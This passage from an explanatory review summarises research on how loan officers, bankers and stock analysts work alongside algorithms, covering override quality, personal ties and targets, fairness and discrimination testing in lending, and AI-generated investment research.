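| The note discussed business prospects | +0.22 | +0.02* | +0.47 |
| The note mentioned family support | +0.46 | +0.20* | +0.79 |
| The note explained a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| A client or acquaintance had referred the borrower | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.15* |
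| The officer and borrower came from the same province | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31* |
| The customer officer worked in a remote area | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20* |
| The officer was behind the usual pace of approvals | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| The borrower had loans from other lenders | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| The officer requested documents the system had already processed | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| The officer decided during a peak hour | −0.23 | 0.00* | −0.60 |
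| The officer decided just before or after a public holiday | −0.39 | −0.22* | −0.85 |

All five signs of soft information were associated with a larger contribution from the officer. A note about a lawsuit or an odd cash flow can give the officer a reason to discount a bad figure in the record, as the roadworks did in the bakery example. The effects are modest, but the average contribution is also small, at 0.21 points.

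### Personal ties, targets and tired officers

Sharing a home province with the borrower worsened loan officers' decisions more than any kind of soft information improved them. The study suggests that officers were lenient toward borrowers from their own province, and that this outweighed any extra knowledge they had about them. Loan officers also contributed less on applications from remote areas. They are supposed to visit the customer officers, partly to stop them from misrepresenting applicants, and long journeys probably make those visits rarer.

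Targets had a similar effect. The lender treated the number of approvals as an important measure of performance and displayed each officer's progress on a large screen in the meeting room. Officers who had fallen behind the usual pace that day made less profitable changes. Like the American car-loan underwriters who earned a fee for each contract, they had a reason unrelated to the borrower to approve a doubtful loan.

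The evidence on algorithm aversion is weaker, because the researchers measured distrust only indirectly, through two signs. The first is a borrower with loans from other lenders. The researchers reason that the system is better at such complicated cases, so an officer who knows this should leave its recommendation alone. But an officer may trust the system and still find these borrowers difficult to judge. The second sign is a request for documents that the system has already processed, which could also be ordinary diligence. Its effect shrinks to 0.20 points, too small to distinguish from zero, when the researchers consider all the conditions together. At least one officer did distrust the system, citing more than ten years of experience and telling the researchers that "we have better judgement than the model".

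The officers' contribution was also smaller during the busiest hours, from 10 to 11 in the morning and from 4 to 5 in the afternoon, and around public holidays. The researchers interpret this as a sign of mental fatigue.

Until July 2024, the lender's evaluations of officers included no explicit measure of loan quality. It then began giving equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on her loans from the previous 12 months. After the change, notes about business prospects and family support were associated with larger gains, and the harm from home-province ties and remote areas became too small to detect. But the harm from falling behind on approvals grew, as did most of the effects that the researchers attribute to algorithm aversion and fatigue. Perhaps officers who had to answer for defaults examined each case more closely, which tired them and made them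 more willing to override the recommendation.

The new evaluation may not account for the whole change. It applied to every officer at once, so there was no comparison group, and the lender separated its loan approval department from its sales department at about the same time. The loans from late 2024 also had less time to finish, and the study leaves out unfinished loans, so the two halves of the year may contain different kinds of loan. The twelve conditions together explain only about 3% of the variation in the officers' contribution.

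### The profit the recommender would have made

The researchers had to estimate what the Chinese lender would have earned by following its recommender, because it never made the loans on those terms. They scaled each borrower's actual borrowing and repayments to the recommended loan size and applied the recommended interest rate. Where the recommendation was to refuse the loan, they assumed that the lender would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average rate.

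Miao Liu, who had earlier compared Chinese loan officers with a repayment model, criticised this method while serving as the discussant of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*. The calculation assumes that each borrower would have been just as likely to default on the recommended terms as on the officer's. Suppose the recommender proposes 100,000 yuan, the officer lends 200,000, and the borrower defaults but could have repaid the smaller loan. The calculation still counts a default on the recommended 100,000 yuan. The method therefore understates the harm done by the most damaging overrides. Liu added that the assumption implies the recommendations contain no extra information about default, although the lender built the system to assess risk.

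This objection is serious because the officers' estimated contribution came mainly from loan size. Differences in loan size account for more than a third of the variation in that contribution. If the chance of default does not rise with loan size, lending more to borrowers who are profitable on average will raise profit almost automatically.

Liu's other concern was that the data include only loans that officers approved. If an officer approves a doubtful applicant only after hearing something good about him, her positive notes will accompany good loans partly because she turned the other doubtful applicants away. The lender told the researchers that officers rarely refused an applicant whom the recommender supported. Liu suggested counting these refusals. A refusal rate below 5% would make the concern small, but a rate of 20% to 30% would call for much more caution.

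As a first check, the researchers kept only the 15,513 loans on which no payment was ten or more days late. Most of the patterns held, including those for personal ties and targets. The assumption about default is safer for these loans, since a borrower who kept up with the officer's larger loan would probably have kept up with a smaller one. But this test removes the defaults that overrides may have caused, so it cannot measure the resulting losses.

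The study also assumed that borrowers would have drawn the same amount as they actually did, up to the recommended limit. Under this assumption, which removes most of the effect of loan size, only two of the five signs of soft information and one of the four signs of aversion or fatigue still made a detectable difference. Home-province ties, remote areas and pressure over approvals all still had detectable effects. The harm from these conflicts of interest is therefore the study's firmest result. The average gain of 0.209% is much less certain and could disappear if larger loans caused even a modest number of extra defaults.

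### Showing officers the model's reasons

An officer may also override more accurately if she can see why the recommender reached its result. Two field experiments on microloans (very small loans) tested this. They share two authors and have similar designs, so the second is not a fully independent check on the first.

In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) worked with a large Asian microloan company. They varied how much information its loan evaluators saw, whether the evaluators worked with a machine-learning model, and whether they saw an explanation of its recommendations. The short version of an applicant's file contained 12 facts, such as income, home ownership and payment history. The long version added 60 more, including online shopping, phone use and visits to places such as cinemas and hospitals.

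With the long file, 10.6% of loans defaulted when people decided alone and 5.2% when the model did, according to *Better together*, an account from Lu's own business school, the W. P. Carey School of Business. The rate was 3.1% when people decided with the model's recommendation and its explanation. People improved on the model only when they had both the long file and the explanation.

This is probably because an evaluator can use an explanation to see what to question and a long file to check it. In this case, the model relied heavily on online gaming as a sign of creditworthiness, and an evaluator who knew that could look in the file for facts the model had neglected. Lu and Zhang found that evaluators did this without being told to, and that it also narrowed the gap between men's and women's outcomes.

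As in the car-loan experiment, however, the default rate does not show which rejections were wrong. The second experiment, reported in *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), gives some evidence on these. It compared short and long files, each with and without the algorithm's reasons. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, and the size of the gain varied across the four arrangements. Lu said in an interview (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Arizona State University) that the collaboration reduced wrong rejections without significantly increasing wrong approvals.

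Lu also said that showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons barely changed how often they disagreed with it, but did change which recommendations they overrode, so more of their overrides were correct. They did best when they reacted to what the researchers call self-contradiction, where the factors the algorithm highlights don't fit together. A system might recommend refusing the bakery, for example, while most of the factors it lists count in the owner's favour. This gives the officer a specific reason to look again, though it doesn't prove the recommendation wrong.

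Wang and colleagues found that judging borrowers differently from the algorithm was not enough to improve the joint result. It led people to disagree with the algorithm more, and too much disagreement made decisions worse, which is unsurprising when the algorithm is usually right.

The break-even calculation shows how much a lender can gain when officers choose their overrides better. Suppose officers review 1,000 cases and override the model in 50 of them, and that seeing the model's reasons raises the share of correct overrides from 65% to 75%. The lender then goes from losing £2,500 to gaining £2,500. The number of overrides stays the same, so a manager who monitored only the override rate would not notice the change.

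These results depend on explanations that accurately describe how the model works. If a lender attaches a plausible list of reasons that had little influence on the score, the officer can't use a contradiction in the list to judge whether the score is wrong.

### Which cases to send to an officer

The studies conflict on whether officers should handle the hardest cases. The suppliers improved on the model most with obscure private companies, while the Chinese officers did worst with borrowers who had several other loans. Both kinds of customer are hard to judge. There is little information about the obscure companies, so a conversation can add something important. For a borrower with several loans, the system already has many relevant records, and the hard part is combining them. The car-loan underwriters had the same difficulty with complex files.

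A score near the cut-off can reflect either of these two kinds of difficulty. If the bakery's bank defers every applicant with a default risk between 8% and 16%, it will send its officers some people it knows very little about and others it knows a great deal about. The bank could also consider how much of the file is missing, or whether the accounts contain something only the owner can explain. The microloan experiments suggest that officers can also help with full files, provided they see the model's reasons.

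Some overrides are predictable enough to automate. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) examined commercial loans whose scorecard ratings managers had adjusted, often by a lot. Fairly simple machine-learning models could reproduce the managers' final ratings with more than 95% accuracy. If managers keep correcting the same weakness, the lender may be able to fix the scorecard and save the cost of review. But the 95% figure measures how well the models match the managers, not how well they predict default, so automating the adjustments would also reproduce the managers' mistakes. The lender would first need to check that the adjusted ratings predicted repayment better than the original ones.

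Good information is of little use if the officer has a reason to ignore it or no time to think about it. The Chinese lender's officers could all question applicants, but their results varied with personal ties, targets and the time of day. Such influences may help explain the evidence cited in *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) that most lender overrides are either no better than random or favour already advantaged groups.

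Sending officers fewer cases saves money and gives them more time for each one. The Chinese lender's officers met every applicant, and presumably learned nothing useful about many of them. But a lender that reserved meetings for applicants with thin or puzzling files would miss some whose circumstances had changed even though their records looked complete. It could estimate how much it was missing by also sending officers a small random sample of the remaining applications and tracking how those loans turned out.

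## Does human review make lending fairer?

Human review does not reliably make lending fairer. In the main studies, people did little to correct biased recommendations, and some of their own decisions disadvantaged women, foreigners or minority applicants. Reviewers can correct a refusal based on incomplete data, though few studies have tested how well they do this.

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating an applicant differently because of race, sex or another legally protected characteristic. A loan officer does this if she forgives late payments only for white applicants. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that disadvantages one group without a good enough business reason. A lender may do this if it refuses everyone with less than ten years of credit history, which excludes most people who immigrated recently.

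### Where an unfair result comes from

Unfairness can come from the model. It learns from past lending, so its predictions are often less accurate for groups that lenders used to turn away. Removing race or sex from the data doesn't necessarily help, because other facts, such as an address, can stand in for them.

Reviewers can also be a source of unfairness, like the Chinese loan officers who were lenient toward borrowers from their home province. Or the unfairness can come from how reviewers use an algorithm's recommendations, for example if they accept those about one group and question those about another.

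Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply to a bank for loans, and both groups are equally likely to repay. A model recommends approving 700 applicants from each group. Loan officers then approve 60 of the applicants it recommends refusing in group A, but only 15 in group B. They also refuse 10 of the applicants it recommends approving in group A and 40 in group B. The bank ends up approving 75% of group A and 67.5% of group B. The officers created this 7.5-point gap by changing only 125 of the model's 2,000 recommendations.

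Leniency towards group A accounts for 4.5 of those points. This leniency is hard to detect because the people who benefit won't complain and the people in group B don't know the bank made exceptions for others.

### An experiment with bankers and recruiters

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, about half from banking and the rest from human resources.

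The bankers chose between real people who had earlier played a game about trust. Each "applicant" had received a loan of 100 units, worth €4.30, which grew to 300, and could then return as much of it as they liked. Each banker saw 12 pairs of applicants, picked one from each pair, and earned what one of the chosen applicants had returned. The recruiters made similar choices, but earned more if the person they hired was good at adding numbers.

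Some participants decided alone. Others saw recommendations from a "fair" model, which ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" model, which used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told people who used the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed the grade the model gave each applicant for being male or female. A real lending model would rarely show its bias so clearly, so these reviewers had an unusually good chance to notice it.

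The warning made no detectable difference. Participants were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, and they rated the two as equally fair. They didn't follow either model closely. Even when one applicant had a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The recommendations still affected who got chosen. Participants who decided alone tended to favour women and Germans. The fair model removed the preference for women, but German participants who used it still favoured Germans. The generic model shifted choices towards men and away from Italians. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, describes the shift towards men as discrimination against women, but the longer report finds that the preference for women reversed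 mainly among male participants.

The results are better evidence about bankers and recruiters together than about lending. Bankers who decided alone showed no preference by gender or nationality and gave more weight to income, so the initial preference for women came mainly from the recruiters.

Overriding the models didn't help the bankers financially either. Those with the generic model received about 110 units back per loan and would have received 120 by following it. Those with the fair model received 107 and would have received 115 by following it. Bankers without a model received 109, roughly what they would have received by choosing at random. The models' advantage is probably overstated, because the models were trained on the same 528 applicants the participants judged.

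Gaudeul and colleagues then interviewed 13 of the professionals. Many said they would put their employer's policy and interests before their own view of what was fair, and some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it matched the company's strategy. One said that "a bank is there to make money, not to help people". The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. If these answers are typical, a bank can't expect its reviewers to override unfair recommendations that appear to serve the bank.

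### Automation and race in American lending

The experiment used small sums and an artificial game. Two large American studies used real loans, and each had data the other lacked.

*Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) studies the Paycheck Protection Program, which supported small businesses during the pandemic. Private lenders made the loans, but the government guaranteed them in full, and a firm's payroll determined how much it could borrow. Lenders therefore had no credit risk to assess, but they had far more applications than they could process and could choose whom to serve first.

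Fintech lenders, the online lenders with the most automated systems, made 26.5% of their loans to Black-owned firms, compared with 3.3% for small banks. Much of this difference came from the size and location of the businesses, because automated lenders could afford to make smaller loans and didn't need a branch nearby.

Two other comparisons come closer to isolating the effect of automation. When some smaller banks automated their processing, the share of their loans that went to Black-owned firms rose by 6 percentage points relative to similar banks, from a starting level of 4.4%. Adjusting for loan size and firm type reduced the increase to 4.3 points. The increase was larger in areas with more racial hostility, which suggests that automation reduced the influence of prejudice.

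The other comparison used about 280,000 applications that Lendio, an online marketplace, had sent to different lenders almost at random. Fintech lenders were as likely to lend to Black-owned firms as to others, while conventional lenders were 3.9 percentage points less likely to do so. A Black-owned firm whose application went to a conventional lender was also more likely to end up without any loan from the programme.

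The researchers usually had to infer the owner's race from a name and location. More importantly, the banks had automated clerical work, such as checking payrolls, and not risk assessment. The study is therefore good evidence that people can introduce bias even when there is no risk to judge, but it doesn't show that a model predicting default would be fair.

Mortgage records give a better view of risk. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) examined nearly nine million American applications from 2018 and 2019. An automated system had made a recommendation on each application without using the applicant's race or neighbourhood, and the lender's underwriter then made the final decision.

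Lenders refused about 18% of Black applicants, a rate roughly 9 points higher than for white applicants. But the automated recommendations also had a gap of about 9 points, so following them strictly would not have closed the gap. Black applicants' credit scores were about 40 points lower on average, and their debts were larger relative to their incomes. Earlier discrimination, such as in employment, may have caused some of these differences, which still affect the recommendations of a system that ignores race.

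The underwriters' decisions added a smaller disparity. Among applicants with the same recommendation and similar credit scores, debts and other recorded facts, lenders refused Black applicants 2 percentage points more often than white applicants. The gap was 1.4 points for Asian applicants and 1 point for Hispanic applicants. As in the example of groups A and B, lenders were more likely to override the system by refusing minority applicants it supported and by approving white applicants it did not.

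Even these gaps probably overstate the discrimination. Bhutta and colleagues lacked data on some facts that lenders use, such as an applicant's savings. The automated system, which used more of these facts, was 1.5 points less likely to support a Black applicant than a white one with the same recorded facts, so some difference in risk must have been missing from the researchers' data. The system showed almost no such gap for Hispanic and Asian applicants, which makes this explanation weaker for them. But the least strict lenders had almost no unexplained gap for any of the minority groups, which suggests that tough standards on unrecorded facts account for part of the gap elsewhere. The version of the paper published in 2025 puts the unexplained gap at 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 in a well-known study of lending in the early 1990s.

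Older research was more favorable to automation. NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* (2019) reported that lenders who dealt with applicants in person rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable white applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. Bhutta and colleagues object that such estimates leave out credit scores. The NBER article also reported that minority borrowers paid more even when the lender was algorithmic.

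Mortgage lenders must report their decisions to regulators, who check them for discrimination. The pandemic programme gave lenders no specific guidance on whom to serve first, which may be why bias was easier to find there.

### What a reviewer can put right

None of these studies tested the main argument for human review, which is that a person can hear about circumstances that the data omit. The participants in the European experiment couldn't speak to the applicants, and the pandemic lenders had no risk to assess. Mortgage underwriters can ask questions, and may overlook a blemish on a credit record if the applicant has a good explanation. But the mortgage data don't identify those cases, so researchers can't measure any benefit from them separately.

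This kind of review could matter most to people with short or patchy credit records, as the suppliers' own knowledge helped most with little-known companies. There is also some evidence that review can narrow the gap between groups, as it did between men and women in Lu and Zhang's microloan experiment.

A bank can limit the risk by having officers review only refusals. Officers can then correct wrong rejections without creating new ones, but they can still widen the approval gap between groups if they are more forgiving towards one. The bank could make this less likely by asking every refused applicant the same question, such as whether something temporary explains the bad figures, and by making officers record the fact that changed their minds.

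More context doesn't always make lending fairer, though. One professional whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed said information about marital status and social housing was missing. US law prohibits lenders from discriminating by marital status, and living in social housing can be a proxy for other protected characteristics.

### Flagging the uncertain cases

A lender could also direct officers' attention to the cases where the model's predictions are least certain. *Unequal Uncertainty* compares two ways of doing this. Under selective abstention, a form of deferral, the officer decides uncertain cases without seeing the model's prediction. Under selective friction, the officer sees every prediction, and a yellow flag marks the uncertain ones.

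The paper measures uncertainty by entropy. If *p* is the predicted chance of default, the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). It is 0 when the model predicts an outcome with certainty and has a maximum of 1 when *p* is 50%. The lender flags every applicant whose entropy is above a chosen level. At a level of 0.8, for example, it would flag applicants whose chance of default is between about 24% and 76%.

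This works if the lender refuses people whose chance of default is above 50%, as in the paper's simplified model. But the bakery's bank breaks even at 11.8%, so it would flag people it was going to refuse by a wide margin and not flag the bakery, whose chance of default is 14%. A real lender would need to flag scores near its own cut-off.

Once a case has a flag, there are four possible outcomes.

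| Uncertain recommendation | Officer's decision | What may explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Refuse | She checked the file and agreed, or she deferred to the model and passed on its bias |
| Approve | Refuse | She knew something the model did not, or she acted on prejudice or took the flag as a bad sign |
| Approve | Approve | She confirmed the applicant's prospects, or she accepted the recommendation without looking |
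| Refuse | Approve | She supplied a fact that was missing from the data, or she favoured someone she liked |

The paper's main concern is officers who refuse applicants the model would approve. Groups with less data tend to get more uncertain predictions, and therefore more flags for review. Suppose the system flags 10% of the applicants the model would approve in group A and 30% in group B, and officers refuse one in ten of the flagged applicants from each group. Officers then refuse 1% of these applicants in group A and 3% in group B, even though they treat flagged applicants from both groups alike.

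Loan officers could help most by approving applicants whom the model would refuse for lack of data. *Unequal Uncertainty* suggests that this may not happen often, citing the poor record of human overrides. But that evidence comes from research by Angelova and colleagues on judges' bail decisions, so it reveals little about loan officers.

The paper still favors friction over abstention under Britain's Equality Act. Abstention sends some groups through a slower, less consistent process more often, and withholds a prediction that might have helped. Friction avoids both problems, but it could also be unlawful if the flags led to biased refusals. It is not yet known whether friction improves decisions.

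### How American lenders test for discrimination

American lenders have tested their models for discrimination for decades. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about this testing. Every regulated lender in the study had a team for it.

The team usually starts by ranking models by risk, and it looks most closely at those that approve or price loans. It then reviews the facts each model uses. Some lenders keep a red list of forbidden facts, a yellow list of those that need more analysis and a green list of those clearly linked to creditworthiness.

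Next, the team compares results across groups, often with the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by another's. Because lenders are wary of collecting data on race, many estimate it from surnames and addresses.

If a model does badly, the team looks for an alternative that performs about as well with a smaller gap. Most lenders remove one input at a time and retrain the model. A few build thousands of versions and choose the fairest one that loses no more than 1% or 2% in performance.

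The search for fairer models often runs into obstacles inside the firm. Many lenders don't let the people who build models see data on race, for fear of disparate treatment. Some developers can't see the test results either, so they know they must change a model but not what is wrong with it. Business managers can also reject a fairer version if it performs slightly worse. One interviewee said that firms may let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, but won't accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity.

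Tests of a model can't detect bias in the decisions people make afterwards. In the example of groups A and B, the recommender's adverse impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, but the ratio for the final decisions is 0.9. To find the cause, the bank would need to compare overrides in each direction among applicants with similar files, much as Bhutta and colleagues did for mortgages.

### Weaker enforcement in the United States

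The people Black and colleagues interviewed did this work mainly because of regulators' regular examinations, and worried less about lawsuits. One said that without the legal risk, "We wouldn't even do this review." Examiners can look for discrimination before anyone complains, which matters when the people harmed don't know that others received better treatment.

That pressure is now weaker. Since the interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, has removed liability for disparate impact from its main rule on credit discrimination. According to Black and colleagues, courts have consistently found that the underlying law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, prohibits disparate impact, so lenders could still face lawsuits.

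The change gives lenders less reason to look for fairer models. It is still illegal for an officer to forgive late payments only for white applicants, because that is disparate treatment.

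## What do people add when an algorithm advises on investments and strategy?

People improve an algorithm's investment analysis most when they know something missing from its data, such as how a company in trouble might recover. They also make customers more willing to follow an algorithm's advice, which helps only if the advice is good. When managers adjust a model's output across a whole portfolio, they can account for risks that are not in the model's data. But banking supervisors have found signs that some of these adjustments follow the bank's profits rather than its risks.

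### A banker with the final say

In 2021, one of Germany's largest savings banks was considering letting its customers invest in personal loans. The investor earns interest if the borrower repays and loses money if the borrower defaults. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), Yang, Bauer and colleagues worked with the bank to test what a banker adds to an algorithm's advice on these loans.

The researchers trained a neural network on about 1.06 million past loans from an online lending platform. It estimated the chance of default from seven facts about each loan, including the interest rate and the borrower's income and occupation. In tests on other loans, it was right 73% of the time about whether the borrower would default. It recommended investing in a loan if the expected payoff was higher than the payoff from not investing.

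In the first stage, 27 experienced bankers each judged ten loans. They saw the same seven facts as the network and never met the borrowers, so they had no soft information. For each loan, they rated the risk and recommended for or against it, then saw the network's risk rating and could change both answers. The researchers withheld the network's recommendation so that bankers wouldn't just copy it. Bankers could earn €10 for a correct recommendation.

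The bankers moved closer to the network's ratings after seeing them, but their final recommendations still differed from the network's in 30% of cases. They were right about 3 percentage points less often than the network, a difference that could easily be chance. Giving bankers the final say therefore had no clear effect on the quality of the advice, though with so few bankers and loans, the experiment could have missed a modest change for better or worse.

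The researchers then offered advice to customers visiting two of the bank's branches, and analysed the decisions of 130 of them. For each of ten loans, customers had €100 to invest or keep, and decided once before the advice and once after it. The researchers paid some customers, chosen by lottery, the result of one of their decisions. They randomly assigned customers to be told that their advice came from an AI (45 customers), a banker working with an AI (42) or a banker (43). Both banker groups received the same advice, which was the bankers' most common final answer for each loan.

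The AI and the bankers each gave the right recommendation on seven of the ten loans, but customers followed the bankers' recommendations more often. On the four loans where the advice was identical, customers followed 79% of the recommendations from a banker with an AI and 68% of those from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers, the gap was 15.5 percentage points. It was 21.3 points for the riskier loans and too small to distinguish from zero for the others.

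Yang and colleagues estimate that customers who had a banker with an AI received payoffs 44.92% higher than those who had only the AI. The researchers used a logarithmic scale, on which a total loss counts very heavily, so the customers with a banker didn't necessarily have 45% more money on average. Suppose a default wipes out a €100 stake and every other choice leaves the customer with €100. If the share of wiped-out stakes falls from 10% to 2%, the average payoff rises by about 9%, but the same change appears as roughly 45% on the researchers' scale.

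### Why reassurance can spread bad advice

Customers followed advice about as often when they thought it came from a banker alone as when they thought it came from a banker with an AI. Their trust in the pair therefore probably didn't depend on expecting two advisers to catch each other's mistakes.

Yang and colleagues looked for another explanation in a 2024 online experiment, analyzing data from 87 German-speaking participants. Everyone received the same advice and learned that it was right about 70% of the time. Participants still followed it 7.1 points more often when they believed a banker had been involved. Yet before they learned who would advise them, they had estimated a banker's accuracy at below 70% on average.

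The banker seems to have influenced participants by reassuring them. Among participants who felt unsure of their own decisions, a banker's involvement raised "emotional trust", the researchers' term for roughly how comfortable someone feels relying on an adviser. Participants with more of this trust followed the advice more often. The evidence that trust led them to follow the advice is weaker, because the researchers could randomly assign the adviser but not the trust. Some participants may have reported more trust because they already agreed with the advice.

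Reassurance makes people more likely to follow bad advice as well as good. Suppose a correct recommendation leaves a customer €10 better off than her own choice would have, and a wrong one €10 worse off. A banker's involvement persuades 15 more customers out of every 100 to follow the recommendation. Those 15 can expect to gain €60 in total if 70% of the recommendations are right, but to lose €30 if only 40% are. Yang and colleagues give the same warning about banks whose AI is unreliable.

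This also gives a bank a commercial reason to involve a banker who changes nothing. The bankers in the experiment spent about a minute on each loan. A customer can't tell whether a banker examined the advice in that minute or approved it without checking, and may find the banker's involvement equally reassuring either way.

### Stock analysts against an AI analyst

The German bankers had no information that the network lacked, but stock analysts often have information that an algorithm does not, because they follow a few companies for years and talk to the people who run them. Many publish target prices, which are forecasts of a company's share price, usually a year ahead. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, built an "AI analyst" to forecast the same prices.

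In an earlier draft (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), the sample contained about 948,000 target prices for 6,190 companies, from 11,341 analysts. For each target price, the AI analyst made its own forecast from company accounts, industry and economic data, and the text of company disclosures, using only information that was public before the human analyst's forecast. The researchers excluded analysts' forecasts from the AI's data so that its forecasts wouldn't draw on their judgement.

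Maryland Smith Research's *Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (2024), an account from Cao's business school, reports that the AI's forecast was closer than the analyst's to the actual result 54.5% of the time from 2001 to 2018. When the researchers removed the analysts' predictable biases, which come from incentives or psychology, the analysts' share of closer forecasts rose only from 45.5% to 46.5%.

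The 2022 draft reported a larger improvement, from 44.2% to 48.2%, and concluded that correctable bias explained around 69% of the gap between analysts and the AI. The same calculation with the published figures gives about 22%. Most of the AI's lead therefore seems to come from something other than correctable bias, probably its ability to process more information.

The AI did best where there was a lot of public information. Analysts did better with small companies whose shares rarely trade, and with companies whose value lies in things like research and staff rather than buildings and machines. They also did better when a company was in financial distress or its competitors were changing quickly. Similarly, in the trade-credit experiment, suppliers improved on a credit model mainly for obscure private companies.

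The researchers then added the analysts' forecasts to the AI's data. The combined model beat 57.8% of analysts' forecasts and outperformed the AI alone in most years, according to the researchers' summary in IR Impact, *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023). It also avoided about 90% of the analysts' extreme errors and 40% of the AI's. In the draft, an extreme error is one larger than 90% of analysts' recent errors on the same company. An investor who could be ruined by one bad forecast may value avoiding these errors more than improving the typical forecast.

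Analysts working alone were at a disadvantage when there was a lot of public information, but they added no less to the combined model. The model could process that information, so analysts only had to contribute what it lacked.

### When the algorithm weighs the person's forecast

In the combined model, analysts made their forecasts without using an AI, and an algorithm then worked out how much weight to give them. This reverses the arrangement in which a loan officer considers an algorithm's recommendation and can override it. The advantage is that analysts don't need to know when they are more reliable than the AI, because the algorithm can learn this from past results.

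A general-purpose language model has no such training on a firm's own analysts, and may weight their forecasts by whether they are labelled human or machine. In *Human aversion?*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, to combine pairs of forecasts into one. The instructions described each forecaster as a human or a machine-learning model, or didn't identify it. Each arrangement ran for 200 rounds, and in each round GPT-4 received the previous correct answer and both forecasters' latest results.

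The weight on the human's forecast is |*m* − *f*| / (|*h* − *f*| + |*m* − *f*|), where *h* is the human's forecast, *m* is the machine's and *f* is GPT-4's final answer. For example, if the human forecasts 100, the machine forecasts 120 and GPT-4's final answer is 112, the weight on the human's forecast is 8/20, or 40%.

When the two forecasters had similar error rates, describing one as human reduced its weight by 1.2 to 1.5 percentage points, from a baseline of about 60%. The reduction reached 2.5 points when the human had the larger errors and came second in the instructions. These effects are small. If the forecasts are 20 apart, as in the example, a change of 1.5 points moves the final answer by 0.3.

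Feng and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4 penalised human errors more severely than machine errors. In one of their regressions, however, the penalty was slightly larger for machine errors. Compared with an unidentified forecaster, each extra unit of error lowered the machine's weight by 0.075 points and the human's by 0.063.

The researchers also asked GPT-4 to rate its trust in each forecaster. When both forecasters had high error rates, the human label made no detectable difference to the rating, even though it reduced the weight GPT-4 gave the forecast. So a firm can't find out how a language model treats its analysts by asking it. The firm would have to give the model the same forecasts under different labels and compare the answers.

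### Language models that write the research

The AI analyst that Cao and colleagues built produced a number, but newer AI agents search for information and write a full report with forecasts, a target price and a recommendation to buy, hold or sell. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026), a JPMorganChase project, compared four such agents with professional analysts.

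The professional reports came from two research firms and covered 25 large American companies in early 2025. The agents wrote reports on the same companies at about the same dates. GPT-5 graded their quality on a scale from 1 to 4, after a trial in which it agreed with human experts on 80% of comparisons. The table shows the results for one of the firms. Each row gives the best agent's result, which makes the agents look better than any one of them was, because no single agent did best in every row.

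| Measure | Analysts | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality of the report | 2.84 | 2.31 |
| Depth of analysis | 3.73 | 3.00 |
| Quality of assumptions | 1.91 | 2.00 |
| Error in revenue forecasts | 10.6% | 18.7% |
| Error in operating income forecasts | 5.3% | 16.8% |
| Error in free cash flow forecasts | 51.9% | 9.5% |
| Share price moved as recommended within 3 months | 64.5% | 72.7% |
| Share price moved as recommended within 6 months | 53.3% | 76.9% |

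The analysts were much better at forecasting most parts of a company's income, but the agents were at least as good at recommending which shares to buy or sell. The share-price results are weak evidence because they cover only 25 companies over a few months, and an agent that mostly recommended buying would look skilful if the market rose. The agents ran on models from 2025, so current models may have narrowed or closed the forecasting gap.

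Most analysts will probably use such tools rather than compete with them. Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, studied what happened after the data company FactSet added a generative AI tool to its platform in December 2023. They took 46,853 analysts' reports from the United States and compared those that cited FactSet with those that didn't, before and after the change.

After the change, the FactSet reports drew on 26% more sources, covered 24% more topics and used 21% more methods of analysis. They also came out sooner after companies announced earnings. But their earnings forecasts became less accurate relative to other analysts'. The decline was concentrated among analysts who covered complicated sets of companies, worked in small teams or revised several forecasts on the same day.

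The new reports contained more conflicting signals, and busy analysts probably lacked the time to sort them out. AI made information easier to find, but people still had to decide which of it mattered. The extra information itself doesn't seem to have been the problem, because when Xue and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on the same kinds of information, its forecasts didn't get worse.

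The researchers could see which reports cited FactSet but not who used the AI tool. FactSet's share of reports also rose from about 25% to nearly 50%, with the largest increases at smaller brokerage firms, so the later reports may have come from a different mix of analysts. They adjusted for this in several ways and found similar results, but can't rule out that a different mix affected the findings.

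In *Generative AI-enhanced Sector-based Investment Portfolio Construction*, Kwon and Mendoza-Arriaga (2025) asked language models from five companies to choose shares from sectors of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Many of the portfolios did poorly in a volatile period. They performed better and more steadily when a conventional mathematical method was used to combine the chosen shares. Correcting some of a language model's weaknesses may therefore require a second, simpler model rather than a person.

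### How managers adjust a loan-loss model

People who choose shares or advise customers consider one investment at a time. Senior managers also have to judge whether a model's overall picture of the economy is out of date, and banks do this regularly when they estimate loan losses.

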